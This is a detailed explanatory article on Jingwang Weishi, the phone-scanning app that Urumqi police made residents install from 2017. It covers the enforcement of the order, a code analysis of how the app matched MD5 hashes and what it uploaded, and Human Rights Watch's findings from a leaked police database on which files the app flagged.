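# Jingwang Weishi, the phone-scanning app that Xinjiang police made residents install

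## What is Jingwang Weishi, and how were residents made to install it?

Jingwang Weishi (净网卫士, "Clean Net Guard") is an Android app that the authorities in Urumqi, capital of the Xinjiang region in north-west China, ordered residents to install from July 2017. It searched a phone's storage for copies of files on a police list of banned material and told the user to delete any it found. It also sent a report of the matches, along with numbers that identify the phone, to a server of Landasoft, a Chinese company that built software for the Urumqi police. Most of what outsiders know about the code comes from a report that the Open Technology Fund, an internet-freedom programme with US government funding, commissioned from researchers and published in April 2018.

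### Xinjiang before the app

About 13 million Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, according to Human Rights Watch's *China's 'Big Brother' App* (2019). Riots broke out in Urumqi in July 2009. A series of attacks followed in 2013 and 2014, including a mass knifing at a train station that killed 33 people, according to Motherboard's *China Residents Forced To Install Surveillance App*. In May 2014, the Chinese government began its "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism" in the region.

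The campaign grew much harsher after Chen Quanguo became the regional Communist Party chief in August 2016. According to Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023), automated systems from 2017 flagged people as "untrustworthy" on broad and arbitrary grounds, and police interrogated them and often sent them to political education camps or, after short closed trials, to prison. The government defends its measures on national security grounds. Human Rights Watch calls the abuses crimes against humanity, and the UN human rights office wrote in 2022 that they may be.

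The authorities particularly targeted audio and video recordings. A national anti-terrorism law of December 2015 banned spreading images or information about "terrorist" activities, and Xinjiang had its own rules against multimedia that promoted terrorist ideas. BuzzFeed News' *China Is Forcing People To Download An App* reported that many residents took those rules to cover ordinary pictures and videos with religious or cultural content. A phone full of songs, sermons and family videos could therefore get its owner into trouble, and the police wanted a quick way to search many phones.

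### APKs, device identifiers and hashes

Android installs apps from files called APKs. An app store usually downloads the APK, but a phone can also install one from a web link. Residents downloaded the Jingwang Weishi APK by scanning a QR code that contained such a link.

Device identifiers are numbers that identify a phone or its SIM card. The IMEI belongs to the handset, the IMSI to the subscriber's SIM, and the MAC address to the hardware that connects to a network. Putting a new SIM into a phone changes the IMSI but not the IMEI, so a record of both can be used to track the phone through a change of number.

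An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f) that a computer calculates from a file's contents. For example, a text file containing only the word "hello" has the hash 5d41402abc4b2a76b9719d911017c592. A copy on another phone has the same hash, even under a different name. If the first letter is capitalised, the hash becomes 8b1a9953c4611296a827abf8c47804d7, which looks nothing like the original. A list of hashes lets an app recognise exact copies of banned files without carrying the files, but a video that has been trimmed or compressed again will not match.

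### The orders of June and July 2017

On 27 June 2017, officials in Urumqi's Baoshan district issued a notice ordering residents and business owners to bring their identity cards, phones, laptops, external drives and memory cards to the local police post by 1 August for "registration and scanning". The scans were meant to find "terrorist videos". An employee at the Baoshan committee's offices confirmed by phone to reporters for Radio Free Asia's *Xinjiang Authorities Take Further Steps Towards Total Digital Surveillance* (2017) that the notice was genuine, and said that the order came from higher up and that the same thing was happening across the city. A Han Chinese officer at the police station said the order applied to everyone from Xinjiang, both Han and minorities. People living elsewhere in China or abroad would have to bring in their devices when they returned. Sophie Richardson, then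 China director at Human Rights Watch, saw no basis for the order in Chinese law unless there was a credible sign of a crime.

Thirteen days later the government of Tianshan, another Urumqi district, issued a directive that moved the scanning onto residents' phones. Radio Free Asia's *China Orders Xinjiang's Android Users to Install App That Deletes 'Terrorist' Content* includes translated extracts. Officials wrote that the purpose was "city-wide coverage" in a clean-up of terrorist video and audio, aimed at "people, materials and thinking", and that a technology company affiliated with the city police had developed an app for this. All Android users in the city, regardless of ethnic group, had to install it to carry out "self-surveillance".

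The instructions told users to open WeChat, China's main messaging app, and download the police app from there. According to Motherboard, the authorities also sent residents the QR code in a WeChat message. Neighbourhood committees and workplaces had to put up notices requiring people to use the app, and further notices with the code had to go up in audio and video shops, housing compounds, universities and crowded public places. "Antiterrorism task-force leaders" across the city had to report full statistics on how they had carried out these measures.

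In extracts from the directive published by Radio Free Asia, anyone who declined to delete the offending content, or tried to save it, would "be pursued according to law". A fuller English translation of the notice also includes warnings that police would make spot checks and that people who failed to install and use the app would face unspecified "administrative punishment".

The translation seems wrong to say that the app automatically deletes the banned material it finds, since users would then have no chance to decline. According to Motherboard's summary of another translation, published by the American news site Mashable, the app would detect the material and users would then have to delete it. Similarly, when the Open Technology Fund's researchers ran the app, it prompted the user to delete the material.

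The directive's wording covered everyone, though later accounts often describe it as an order to Muslims alone. The Express Tribune (2017) wrote of a notice to Muslim citizens, and the Open Technology Fund of an app that the government requires Uyghur residents to use. However, what travellers saw at checkpoints suggests that the police did not treat everyone alike.

The extracts from the directive and the analysis of the code come from closely related organisations, since in 2018 the Open Technology Fund was a programme under Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster. Independent support came five years later, when Human Rights Watch found what it identified as the app's search results in a leaked Urumqi police database. They covered 1.2 million phones over nine months of 2017 and 2018. Urumqi has about 3.5 million residents, so installation on that scale was not voluntary, whatever the exact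 wording of the order.

### How police enforced it

Many reports mention street checks for the app, but fewer include first-hand testimony, and some repeat other outlets' reporting. The Express Tribune took its story from Mashable, whose article relied on Radio Free Asia. UNPO (2017), an organisation for unrepresented peoples, reposted the Mashable article.

A Uyghur writer whom BuzzFeed News calls T. described a stop at a petrol station in July 2017. Police let only the driver in to fill up, so T.'s wife waited outside, where an officer asked for her phone, went through it and installed an app. When she asked what it was, he said it was for her protection and would help police find her if she ran into criminals. T. said she was "in no position to refuse". She believed the app was Jingwang Weishi, and the date fits. But the officer's explanation does not fit a file scanner very well, and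 Xinjiang police were also pressing residents to install Baixing Anquan, a separate app for sending tips to the police. The story is good evidence that an officer could install software on a stranger's phone at will, but weaker evidence that the app was Jingwang Weishi.

The clearest description of a check for this app is a traveller's account on Bruce Humes' *The New Xinjiang* (2018). At some checkpoints, officers asked young Uyghurs for their phone passwords, looked at Jingwang Weishi, and matched the phone's registration against the person's identity card. The traveller went through dozens of checkpoints in a week and did not see a single Han person produce an ID. Residents of Urumqi joked about the app on Weibo, a Chinese social network. In August 2017, one posted a photo of a flyer with the QR code and wrote that at least there was no longer any need to worry about phone checks on the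 street.

That hope was misplaced, judging by the police files behind The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021). In one week of April 2018, officers in an Urumqi neighbourhood of about 30,000 people searched 2,057 people with a plug-in device that copies a phone's contents. In an August 2017 report, police had already noted complaints from people whom officers had inspected more than three times. These records concern the plug-in device, so they don't show how often officers looked for the app. They do show that officers in Urumqi routinely handled residents' phones, which would have made a rule that every phone must carry the app easy to enforce.

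The best-known claim about enforcement, and the worst supported, is that residents had ten days to install the app and that anyone police caught without it faced ten days' detention. It comes from an 18 July 2017 tweet, with photos from a checkpoint, by an account that collects censored news from China. Global Voices' *China's Xinjiang Residents Are Being Forced to Install Surveillance Apps* quoted the tweet and clearly identified it as the source, but other outlets did not. International Business Times' *China Forces Muslims To Install Anti-Terrorist Surveillance App On Phones* attributed the claim to "local news outlets" and extended it to people who delete the app. Notebookcheck repeated the ten-day figure without mentioning a tweet. Motherboard, citing Mashable, reported ten days' detention for a different offence, failing to delete banned files.

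The ten-day figure may still be right. The fuller translation of the directive includes a threat to punish people who fail to install the app, and the Twitter post mentions a text message, never published, in which officials could have specified the penalty. But neither translation contains the figure, and neither Radio Free Asia nor BuzzFeed News reports anyone being detained for lacking the app. It is safest to treat the ten days as a rumour from the time, and the threat of punishment and the checks as real.

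### Beyond Urumqi, and after 2018

The evidence that residents had to install Jingwang Weishi includes a written order and a log of phones for the city of Urumqi, but only scattered testimony for the rest of Xinjiang. Writers who say that "Xinjiang" required the app are usually overgeneralizing from the Urumqi evidence.

The best witness is the traveller on Humes' site, who passed through checkpoints in several cities and came away with the understanding that all Uyghurs had to have the app. Amnesty International's *Restrictions on the right to privacy and to freedom of expression* also states that people have had to install it, citing the BuzzFeed News article and William Drexel's 2020 report for the Uyghur Human Rights Project on Kashgar, a city in the south of the region. Although Amnesty interviewed many former detainees, it relied on other people's reporting for this point.

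In July 2017, a Kazakh resident of Xinjiang told Radio Free Asia that police were already using the app to monitor people, and that this had led to the detention of ten Kazakh women in Ili, a Kazakh prefecture in the region. The women were accused of discussing forbidden things on WeChat. The Open Technology Fund's researchers later found that Jingwang Weishi checks stored files against a list, and they described nothing in it that reads chat messages, so the police probably learned of the conversations some other way. Global Voices retold the story and said the women were arrested soon after installing the app, but Radio Free Asia's sources had not said that.

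Nobody seems to have recorded when the requirement ended. In April 2018, Omer Kanat of the World Uyghur Congress, an exile group, said in Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs in China Forced to Install Surveillance App* that police were still stopping Uyghurs on the street to check that they had the app. The search results in the leaked database also run into 2018, but they may end there only because someone copied the database then, and the app may have stayed in use longer. None of these organisations reports an order withdrawing the requirement.

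### The other Jingwang Weishi

The app is known in English as CleanWebGuard, Net Guard, Clean Net Guard, "web cleansing", or just Jingwang, all of which render the same four Chinese characters. More confusingly, another company was selling a different product under the same Chinese name.

In July 2017, reporters looking for the police app's website evidently found the site of a different product with the same name, a family web filter that Jiangsu Telecom offered its home broadband customers on the other side of China. The filter blocked pornography, scams, viruses and phishing sites, reminded children how long they had been online, and let parents manage a phone remotely. Global Voices quoted the site's text as a description of the app in Xinjiang and warned that state agents or hackers might abuse the "remote control" feature. Radio Free Asia also wrote that the app's website advertised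 a family-friendly filter. Notebookcheck then repeated the passage. The researchers describe no web filter or parental controls in the police app, so the description and the warning both belong to the Jiangsu product.

However, an appendix to the Open Technology Fund report says the researchers got the APK through a QR code on the "main JingWang website", and it gives the Jiangsu filter's address for that site. But the QR code led to the Landasoft server that the police app came from. The link also ends in 650102000000, and 650102 is China's official administrative code for Tianshan district. A family filter in Jiangsu had no obvious reason to display that QR code.

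The researchers may have taken the code from a flyer or a WeChat message and, like the journalists before them, looked up the wrong homepage when they wrote the appendix. Or the Jiangsu site may have shown the code for a time. No source confirms either explanation, but this doesn't affect the identification of the app. The file came from the Landasoft server in either case, and a copy that the Open Technology Fund had obtained separately was the same program, one version older.

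## What did the app do on a phone, step by step?

Jingwang Weishi ran a new scan each time someone opened it, and it sent the phone's identifiers to the Landasoft server even when it found nothing. This comes from the Open Technology Fund report, whose researchers examined versions 1.2 and 1.3 of the app in September and October 2017.

### How the researchers took the app apart

The Open Technology Fund asked the researchers to find out what data the app read and stored on a phone, where it sent that data, whether it had backdoors (hidden ways in for an outsider) or surveillance features, how it updated itself, how securely it handled data, and what privacy problems it might cause.

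The researchers call themselves only "our research team", and Motherboard corrected its article to make clear that they did not work for the Open Technology Fund itself. The fund hired Cure53, a Berlin security firm, to study other Xinjiang police apps, but the firm may not have done this study. In its *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "BXAQ"* (2019), Cure53 claims only one of the earlier studies as its own, that of an app police officers used to report to headquarters, and describes Jingwang Weishi only as "previously examined".

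The team first used a decompiler, a program that turns an APK back into something close to the code its programmers wrote. Where the result was garbled, they read a lower-level version instead. They then ran the app to see what it did. Most of these tests used an emulator, a simulated phone on a laptop, with a fake SIM card and fake GPS positions. Another program recorded the traffic between the emulator and the internet.

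The team also installed the app on a real phone, a Moto G4, after removing its cameras, microphones and antennas. They kept it in an enclosure that blocks radio signals, connected to the Landasoft server through other countries, and destroyed all the equipment afterwards. The Open Technology Fund report includes long extracts of the code, so readers can check most of the team's descriptions against it. Those descriptions match the code, with one small exception described below.

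### Starting up

The app first checked the server for the latest version number. If the phone had an older version, it showed a message with the choice to update or close the app. A user who chose to update saw an extra warning if the phone was using mobile data, then got the new APK and Android's usual installation screen. If the version check failed, the app apparently tried again every five seconds.

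Next, the app loaded its list of banned files, identified by their MD5 hashes. The APK contained an initial list, which the app copied into a small database on the phone the first time it ran. The app then sent the server a value from the newest entry, probably a date, and the server replied with any hashes added since. In the tests, a new installation received a batch of extra hashes, and later requests from the same installation returned none. Police could therefore ban another file without issuing a new version of the app. The list that the Open Technology Fund shared with Motherboard had some 47,000 hashes.

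The app then read the phone's IMEI, IMSI, MAC address, phone number, manufacturer and model. It wrote them as a single line in a text file called jbxx.txt. The name is probably short for *jiben xinxi*, Chinese for "basic information".

### Searching the files

Android gives each app a private folder that other apps normally cannot open. Photos, downloads and music usually sit in shared storage, which Android calls "external storage" even when it is built into the phone. Jingwang Weishi went through the shared storage folder by folder, looking for file names with any of 19 endings:

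- **Video:** 3GP, AVI, WEBM, FLV, IVX, MP4, MPG, RMVB, WMV
- **Audio:** AMR, M4A, MP3, RAM, WMA
- **Text:** TXT, HTML, CHM
- **Images:** PNG, JPG

The code checks only a file's extension, so the app would skip a video renamed from .mp4 to .dat. It would also skip a photo ending in .jpeg, because the list has only .jpg. PDF, Word and EPUB files are missing from the list too, although officials had promised in the Tianshan directive that the app would find e-books and documents. The closest format on the list is CHM, a Microsoft format for help files that people also use for e-books.

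For every file of these types larger than ten bytes, the app recorded the name, path, size and MD5 hash. It also calculated an MD5 hash of that hash, for reasons the researchers do not explain. It stored all this in the database on the phone while the screen displayed "security check in progress" and a count of the files processed.

The app then picked out the files whose hashes were on the police list. This method finds only identical copies and involves no machine learning. The app could not judge what a picture showed or what a speaker was saying, so it would miss a new video of an attack until police added its hash to the list.

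False matches were much less of a problem, because two different files almost never have the same MD5 hash by accident. A match meant that the phone held a copy of the listed file. Whoever compiled the list decided which files counted as dangerous.

### What the user saw and what the server received

If the app found matches, it listed them on the screen. The code shows that the user decided whether to delete them, although the directive's wording suggests that the app did. It contains the question "Delete the selected harmful information?" and labels for confirm and cancel buttons.

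Another button saved a picture of the list to the phone's photo gallery. The researchers were not sure why the button was there, since the app saved the picture only when someone pressed it. They suggested that police might use the picture as evidence, and could easily send it from the gallery by Bluetooth or email.

Deleting a file did not keep it out of the report to the server, because the app prepared the report before showing the list of matches on the screen. It wrote the matches to a second text file, files.txt, and packed both text files into an archive called JWWS.zip. After the upload, the app deleted the archive from the phone.

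The Open Technology Fund's researchers write that files.txt contained each matching file's name, path, size and both hashes, but the line of code that writes files.txt includes only the matching file's own hash, name and size. The path, which shows the folder where the user kept the file, therefore probably stayed on the phone.

Suppose two people in Urumqi open the app, each with 500 photos and videos on their phone. One has a video called wedding.mp4 whose hash is on the police list, and the other has no listed files.

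| | Phone with one match | Phone with no matches |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen | wedding.mp4, with the option to delete it | No files to delete |
| jbxx.txt | IMEI, IMSI, MAC address, phone number, manufacturer, model | The same items for this phone |
| files.txt | Hash, name and size of wedding.mp4 | Not in the archive |
| Other photos and videos | Nothing sent | Nothing sent |

The server did not receive the video itself from either phone. But police could learn from the second phone's upload what the phone's number was and that someone had run the app on it. For an innocent user, this was the main loss of privacy, and it happened on every scan.

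The code shows that the app made a record of every file of the 19 types, but sent a file's record off the phone only if its hash matched. Some coverage in April 2018 made the uploads sound much larger. BuzzFeed News reported that the app sent information on every file it found, and quoted a stronger claim from an Open Technology Fund blog post, that users would have "every file stored on their device" sent away. Both may have confused recording files with sending them. The comparison also took place on the phone, not on the server as Radio Free Asia reported.

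### The number in the download link

The QR code's link contains the letters AJLY followed by 650102000000, the number for Tianshan district. The number has the format of a Chinese statistical area code, which the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Statistics explains in its *统计用区划代码和城乡划分代码编制规则* (rules for compiling such codes). The first two digits stand for the province or region, the next two for the city or prefecture, and the next two for the county or urban district. The last six identify the township and then the village, or their urban equivalents. Here 65 is Xinjiang, 6501 is Urumqi, and the six final zeros mean that the code covers all of Tianshan.

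AJLY is probably short for *anjian laiyuan*, "source of the security check". The *anjian* part is fairly safe, because the app kept its results in a folder called "shouji_anjian", or "phone security check". The app stored the AJLY number and attached it to every upload and update download, so Landasoft's server could sort phones by the district whose link they had used.

The number did not show a phone's location. A visitor from another district who scanned a poster in Tianshan would also have carried the Tianshan code. The upload form also had two fields, JD and WD, which look like abbreviations of the Chinese words for longitude and latitude. The app sent both empty and had no permission to read the phone's location.

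The file that held the district code also failed the app's digital signature check, so it had changed after Landasoft signed the app. That would happen if the server inserted each district's code into a copy of the same program. This suggests that other districts had their own links, though the researchers describe only Tianshan's.

### Permissions, and the search for a backdoor

An Android app has to request permission before it can use sensitive parts of a phone. Jingwang Weishi requested permission to:

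- use the internet and check the state of the network and Wi-Fi
- read the phone's identifiers and call status
- read and write shared storage, and attach or detach storage such as memory cards
- start by itself when the phone was switched on.

The app did not request access to contacts, text messages, location, the camera or the microphone. On Android 5, which the researchers used for testing, the list of permissions appeared only once, during installation, and a resident at a police post could easily have tapped past it.

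Some of these permissions allowed more than the app did. The permission to read identifiers also lets an app see whether a call is in progress and which number is on the other end, but the researchers report no code that did this. They also found no code that used the permission to start automatically, and thought that permission might be left over from an earlier or related app. In their tests, the app scanned only while it was open on the screen.

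If the app scanned a phone only when someone opened it, an owner who never did so would have sent the police nothing. This may be one reason officers at checkpoints wanted to look at the app as well as confirm that it was installed. An officer who opened it would have started a new scan.

The Open Technology Fund's researchers found no "obvious" hidden backdoor. They were right to qualify the finding, because they studied two versions of the app from a few weeks in autumn 2017. Both versions did the same things, but the app had been in use since July, and its operators could change it at any time by offering an update. The operators could also have offered a different update to phones inside Xinjiang, which researchers connecting from abroad would not have received. There is no evidence that they did, but the tests could not rule it out.

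Cure53's comparison with another police app gives some support to the view that Jingwang Weishi was a fairly narrow tool. Police at Xinjiang's border installed the other app, Fengcai, which Cure53 calls BXAQ, on travellers' phones. It copied contacts, calendar entries, call records and every stored text message. Jingwang Weishi requested fewer permissions, and Cure53 concluded that Fengcai was more intrusive. Officers removed Fengcai after a single scan, but Cure53 thought that Jingwang Weishi's design, with its official-looking icon, implied that it was meant to stay on a phone.

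### Unencrypted traffic and replaceable updates

Jingwang Weishi sent and received everything unencrypted, over plain HTTP. Anyone who controlled part of the connection, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi network, could read a phone's number and identifiers, along with the names of any banned files on it. The Open Technology Fund wrote in its blog post, quoted by Radio Free Asia, that intercepting the data took only "a trivial amount of technical knowledge".

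An attacker in the same position could also change the traffic. When the app checked for updates, the attacker could reply with a higher version number and a link to a malicious APK. The app would download the APK and open the installation screen. The user, under orders to keep the police app on the phone, would probably agree to install it.

Jingwang Weishi's code shows no check on the updates it downloaded, and Motherboard reported that someone could swap them without the phone detecting it. The researchers describe the updates as unsigned, but the APK was signed with a Landasoft certificate, and Android normally blocks the replacement of an installed app with one signed by somebody else. An attacker could get around that rule by supplying the malicious program as a separate app, perhaps with the same name and icon.

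The most alarming possibility was that an attacker could fabricate evidence. Each match was recorded as one short line of text, and anyone could copy the hashes of banned files from the APK. An attacker who intercepted an upload could add one of those hashes to make it look as if the phone's owner had a terrorist video. The upload code printed in the Open Technology Fund report includes no password or key to prove which phone the data came from. Someone who knew a person's phone number and IMEI might therefore have been able to forge an entire report without intercepting anything. The researchers do not say they tried this, and they describe no real case of it.

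### Early claims about the app

In July 2017, months before the researchers started work, users in China analysed the app and posted their findings. Mashable summarised the findings in an article that UNPO's *East Turkestan* (2017) reproduces. The users were right about the MD5 matching and the collection of IMEI numbers and SIM data. But according to the article, the app also kept copies of the user's WeChat and Weibo records and Wi-Fi login data, and sent them to a server.

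Other outlets expanded the claim as they repeated it. Boing Boing, a US blog, wrote that the app transmitted the user's WeChat and Weibo "databases". IBTimes UK's *What is Jingwang?* reported that the app allegedly monitored and recorded messages.

The versions that the Open Technology Fund's researchers studied did not read chats, and the only Wi-Fi detail they collected was the MAC address. Chat apps generally keep their message databases in private folders, outside the shared storage that Jingwang Weishi searched. But if someone had saved a video from WeChat to shared storage, Jingwang Weishi would have checked it like any other file.

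The Chinese users may have had an earlier version that did more. They may also have mixed the app up with Baixing Anquan, the police app for sending in tips. Mashable noted that the two looked similar, and Boing Boing called Jingwang Weishi "Citizen Safety", which is Baixing Anquan's English name. None of these outlets printed code to support the claim about chats, so the later analysis is much better evidence.

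That analysis makes it doubtful that the app led to the detention of the ten Kazakh women in Ili over WeChat messages, and the dates add to the doubt. Radio Free Asia reported that police detained the women on a Tuesday, which must have been 11 July 2017, one day after officials in Urumqi's Tianshan district issued their directive. Ili is hundreds of kilometres from Urumqi. Police there would have had to install the app, find the messages and act on them almost immediately, unless they had started using it before Urumqi did.

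The Twitter account behind the story of ten days' detention also posted what it called a product description of Jingwang, which Global Voices repeated. According to the description, the product could get past the password on a Windows computer and read the whole hard disk. That must have been some other tool, since Jingwang ran only on Android phones.

BuzzFeed News found that rumours of Jingwang Weishi blocking websites and stopping people from downloading other apps were apparently unfounded, and the researchers describe no code that could interfere with other apps. One Weibo user in Urumqi complained that photos would no longer load in WeChat and blamed the app. A likelier reason is that Xinjiang's internet was already slower and more heavily censored than that of most other parts of China.

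## Which files did the app flag, and how often?

Jingwang Weishi's list of files to flag included beheading videos and calls for jihad, but also Quran readings, wedding songs and a Chinese travel show. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app found a listed file on roughly one phone in 860. Both findings come from Human Rights Watch's May 2023 analysis of the leaked Urumqi police database.

### Hashes without files

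In April 2018, outsiders had about 47,000 of the app's hashes but did not know which files they came from. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, so researchers can identify the file only if they have a copy of it or a record that gives its name.

Researchers and reporters first made progress with a similar list in Fengcai, the app that border police put on travellers' phones. In March 2019, Cure53 could not match any of Fengcai's hashes to a file. That summer, a group of news organisations and researchers found matches using VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files to check them for viruses. Motherboard reported that Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found some of the hashes there. Researchers in Bochum, Germany, then downloaded some of the files, and reporters found more copies online. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Code in Chinese surveillance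 app analysed* (2019) reports that over 2,000 files were reconstructed from 73,315 hashes, or just under 3%.

The files included *Rumiyah*, an Islamic State magazine, and parts of the Quran. Osborne and Cutler (2019), in *Chinese border guards put secret surveillance app on tourists' phones*, also mention weapons manuals, writings by the Dalai Lama, a self-help book called *The 33 Strategies of War* and music by the Japanese metal band Unholy Grave. Motherboard noted that the band has a song called "Taiwan: Another China". The files also included *The Syrian Jihad*, a book by the terrorism scholar Charles Lister, who had briefed Chinese officials and guessed that they would find anything with "jihad" in the title suspicious.

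The sample was small and skewed because the researchers could identify a file only if someone had put a copy online. It also came from a different app, Fengcai. Motherboard reported that its list overlapped "somewhat, but not entirely" with Jingwang Weishi's. Some of the identified files, such as the Dalai Lama's writings, were PDFs, which Jingwang Weishi did not check.

### The list in the police database

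The Intercept obtained the police database in 2019 and wrote about the police reports in it. Elsewhere in the database, Human Rights Watch found a March 2018 version of a table listing about 50,000 files that police called "violent and terrorist". Each row gave a file's name, size, extension and MD5 hash. Human Rights Watch could use the names and the police's labels to work out what many of the files probably were without having copies. This method depends on accurate names, and many names were too vague to identify the files.

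The hashes are the best evidence that the table is genuine. Human Rights Watch says they match the Jingwang Weishi list that the Open Technology Fund obtained, but doesn't say how many do. It also reports that all but 29 of the hashes in the police table were among the 73,314 different hashes that The New York Times extracted from Fengcai in 2019. That overlap is too large to be a coincidence. A forger could have copied the hashes from Fengcai, which Motherboard put online in July 2019, but would then have had to invent tens of thousands of plausible file names to go with them.

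Human Rights Watch concludes that police kept one master list and used it in both apps. The sizes are consistent with a single list that grew from about 47,000 hashes in the Open Technology Fund's copy to 50,000 in March 2018 and 73,000 in 2019. If so, police added more than 21,000 files in roughly the year after March 2018.

A related table in the database contains the same hashes and appears to hold Jingwang Weishi's search results. It lists the IMEI, IMSI and MAC address of every phone searched and, for any match, the file's name, size and type. Human Rights Watch attributes the table to Jingwang Weishi because its format matches the output that the Open Technology Fund's researchers had described. Human Rights Watch does not mention folder paths among the table's contents, which supports the reading of the code that the app never sent the path off the phone.

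### What was on the master list

Human Rights Watch describes several kinds of material:

- violent or gruesome recordings, including beheadings and torture, apparently by Islamic State, Chechen fighters, and Mexican and other drug cartels
- material involving foreign organisations, including the East Turkistan Independence Movement, which the Chinese government calls separatist, the exile-run World Uyghur Congress, and Radio Free Asia's Uyghur-language broadcasts
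- pro-democracy material such as *The Gate of Heavenly Peace*, a documentary about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and massacre
- recordings that mention Syrian cities, including documentaries on Syrian history and two 2015 episodes of *On the Road* (侣行), a popular Chinese travel show
- common Islamic material, including Quran readings and wedding songs.

The travel show is the oddest entry, since its episodes were widely available on Chinese streaming sites, according to China Digital Times' *Xinjiang Police Use Quran Verses To Flag Uyghurs For Interrogation*. Police may have picked some files by searching for words such as the names of Syrian cities, without watching them. That would fit Lister's guess about his book, but nobody has found instructions for compiling the list.

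The app is less likely to have flagged the Quran readings by mistake. *Twenty Years for Learning the Quran*, a report by the Uyghur Human Rights Project, lists reading the Quran, fasting and modest dress among the official "signs of religious extremism" that authorities used to send people to camps.

Human Rights Watch gives percentages only for the files that the app found on phones, which were a small part of the full list. It does not say how much of the full list falls into each category.

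### Eleven million searches and 1,400 phones

Over the nine months, the app made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones. It found 11,000 matches, involving over 1,000 different files on about 1,400 phones. Human Rights Watch rounded up some of its numbers to protect the source of the leak, so any rates calculated from them are approximate.

On average, the app searched each phone about nine times, or once a month. About one search in 1,000 produced a match, and about one phone in 860 had a listed file. About 98% of the files on the master list never appeared on any of the phones.

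The 11,000 matches average about eight per flagged phone, but a typical flagged phone may have held fewer than eight banned files. If the total counts the same file again at each scan, one banned video that stayed on a phone through eight scans would have produced eight matches.

The low rate probably has several causes. Residents knew from the public notices what police were looking for, and could delete risky files before they installed the app. The app also missed altered copies of the files it searched for. Most people in Urumqi are Han Chinese, who were less likely to have recordings of the Quran or Uyghur exile broadcasts.

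Human Rights Watch does not break the results down by ethnicity, so the rate among Uyghurs could have been much higher. For example, if Uyghurs owned an eighth of the phones, or 150,000, and all 1,400 flagged phones were theirs, the app would have flagged about one in 107 of their phones.

### Mostly religious files, but more phones with violence

Human Rights Watch classified both the matched files and the phones that held them, and got very different results. The counts in brackets below come from applying its percentages to 1,000 files and 1,400 phones.

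| Material | Matched files | Flagged phones |
|---|---|---|
| Common Islamic religious material | 57% (570) | 12% (170) |
| Violent or gruesome | Nearly 9% (90) | Nearly 42% (590) |
| Calls for violence, such as "jihad" | 4% (40) | 4% (55) |
| Overtly political | Not given | 6% (85) |
| Unidentified | 28% (280) | 48% (670) |

Most of the different files the app found were religious, but only about one in eight flagged phones was known to hold a religious file. These proportions differ because the first column counts each file once, however many phones it was on. About 90 violent files turned up on some 590 phones, so each must have been on at least six or seven phones on average. The 570 religious files were on only about 170 phones.

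Recordings of the Quran probably explain much of this. The Quran has 114 chapters, and audio versions often have a separate file for each. Human Rights Watch found readings of every chapter among the matches. If nine phones had the same beheading video and a tenth had a complete Quran recitation in 114 files, the app would find 115 different files, 114 of them religious, but nine of the ten phones would be flagged for violence.

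The phone percentages add up to 112% because some phones held more than one kind of material. The 12% for religious material and the 42% for violent material are minimums, because some files were never identified. If every phone with an unidentified file had a religious recording on it, the religious share could be as high as 60%.

The 57% does not mean that most people whom the app flagged had religious recordings on their phones. The 42% is also not a count of suspected terrorists, since a person can receive a cartel video in a group chat without supporting anyone in it. Human Rights Watch found calls for violence on only about 55 of 1.2 million phones.

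### Did people know about the searches?

The versions of the app that the Open Technology Fund's researchers tested in autumn 2017 showed the scan on the screen, although Human Rights Watch writes that the app searched phones "surreptitiously".

A later version may have scanned phones whenever they restarted. The researchers warned that an update could use the app's start-up permission to do this without the user's knowledge, and the search results run into 2018, after the tests. But Human Rights Watch describes no such version, and an average of one search a month seems low for an app that scanned at every restart.

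Human Rights Watch may instead have meant that the app searched the phone openly but reported to the police without telling the user. The researchers published a file of the app's on-screen messages, which covers updates and the deletion of "harmful information" but not the upload. A user could have watched the whole scan without realising that the app was sending the phone's number and identifiers to a server.

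Nobody has explained why the app searched the average phone nine times. In the tested versions, switching back to the app from another one started a new scan, so a resident who opened it at a checkpoint, answered a message and then returned to it would have produced two searches. Many of the repeats could also have come from police checks, or from neighbourhood officials telling people to run the app again. It could also be that most phones were searched once or twice and some were searched dozens of times. Search counts for individual phones would help to settle this, but Human Rights Watch does not publish them.

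### What could happen to someone with a banned file

Xinjiang's authorities detained people over recordings. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked list from Aksu prefecture, in western Xinjiang, of over 2,000 Uyghurs held in political education camps. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 10% of them, or just over 200 people, but did not accuse any of these people of committing, supporting or planning violence.

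About 40 of the 200 people on the list had allegedly downloaded or shared "terrorism" or "extremism" content themselves. The rest were relatives of people who had done so, or of people detained for terrorism or extremism. In 2023, Human Rights Watch summarised the whole group as people held over such content or a relative's, which is slightly too broad, because some of the relatives' cases may have had nothing to do with recordings. The list does not describe what the recordings contained.

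An official who helped run the IJOP, Xinjiang's system for combining data on residents, told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that people who spread terrorism videos were among the first people officials sent to the camps. Later, to meet quotas, officials also arrested drunkards and people they considered lazy, and accused them of extremism.

Some people went to prison. In 2018, a Uyghur former detainee told Human Rights Watch about a 60-year-old man in the same police cell who had sent his daughter an audio recording of an Islamic teaching. She had passed it to a friend. He was sentenced to six years and she to three. This second-hand account covers one case, which involved sharing a recording, not just having one. The US State Department's *2022 Report on International Religious Freedom* also cites reports of long prison sentences for owning a Quran.

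There is no evidence that Jingwang Weishi led to any of these detentions. Aksu is hundreds of kilometres from Urumqi, and the Aksu list names the IJOP as the system that flagged people. The former detainee's account of the father and daughter does not explain how police learned of the recording. Human Rights Watch says that Urumqi police used the master list to flag people for interrogation, but it does not show that any of the 1,400 phone owners was interrogated or sent to a camp.

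### The government's justification, and the legal objection

The government cites counterterrorism and national security as its justification, both in the Tianshan directive and more generally. It has also said that high-tech surveillance has made Xinjiang safer, according to Osborne and Cutler. Human Rights Watch's 2020 analysis quotes the authorities' claim that their technology targets criminals "with precision".

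The attacks of 2013 and 2014 gave the government a real reason to look for people planning violence, and some files on the master list contained calls for violence. But the claim of precision does not fit the app well, because many of the listed files were not violent at all. Even when a file was violent, a match did not help police distinguish a person planning an attack from someone who had saved a video out of curiosity.

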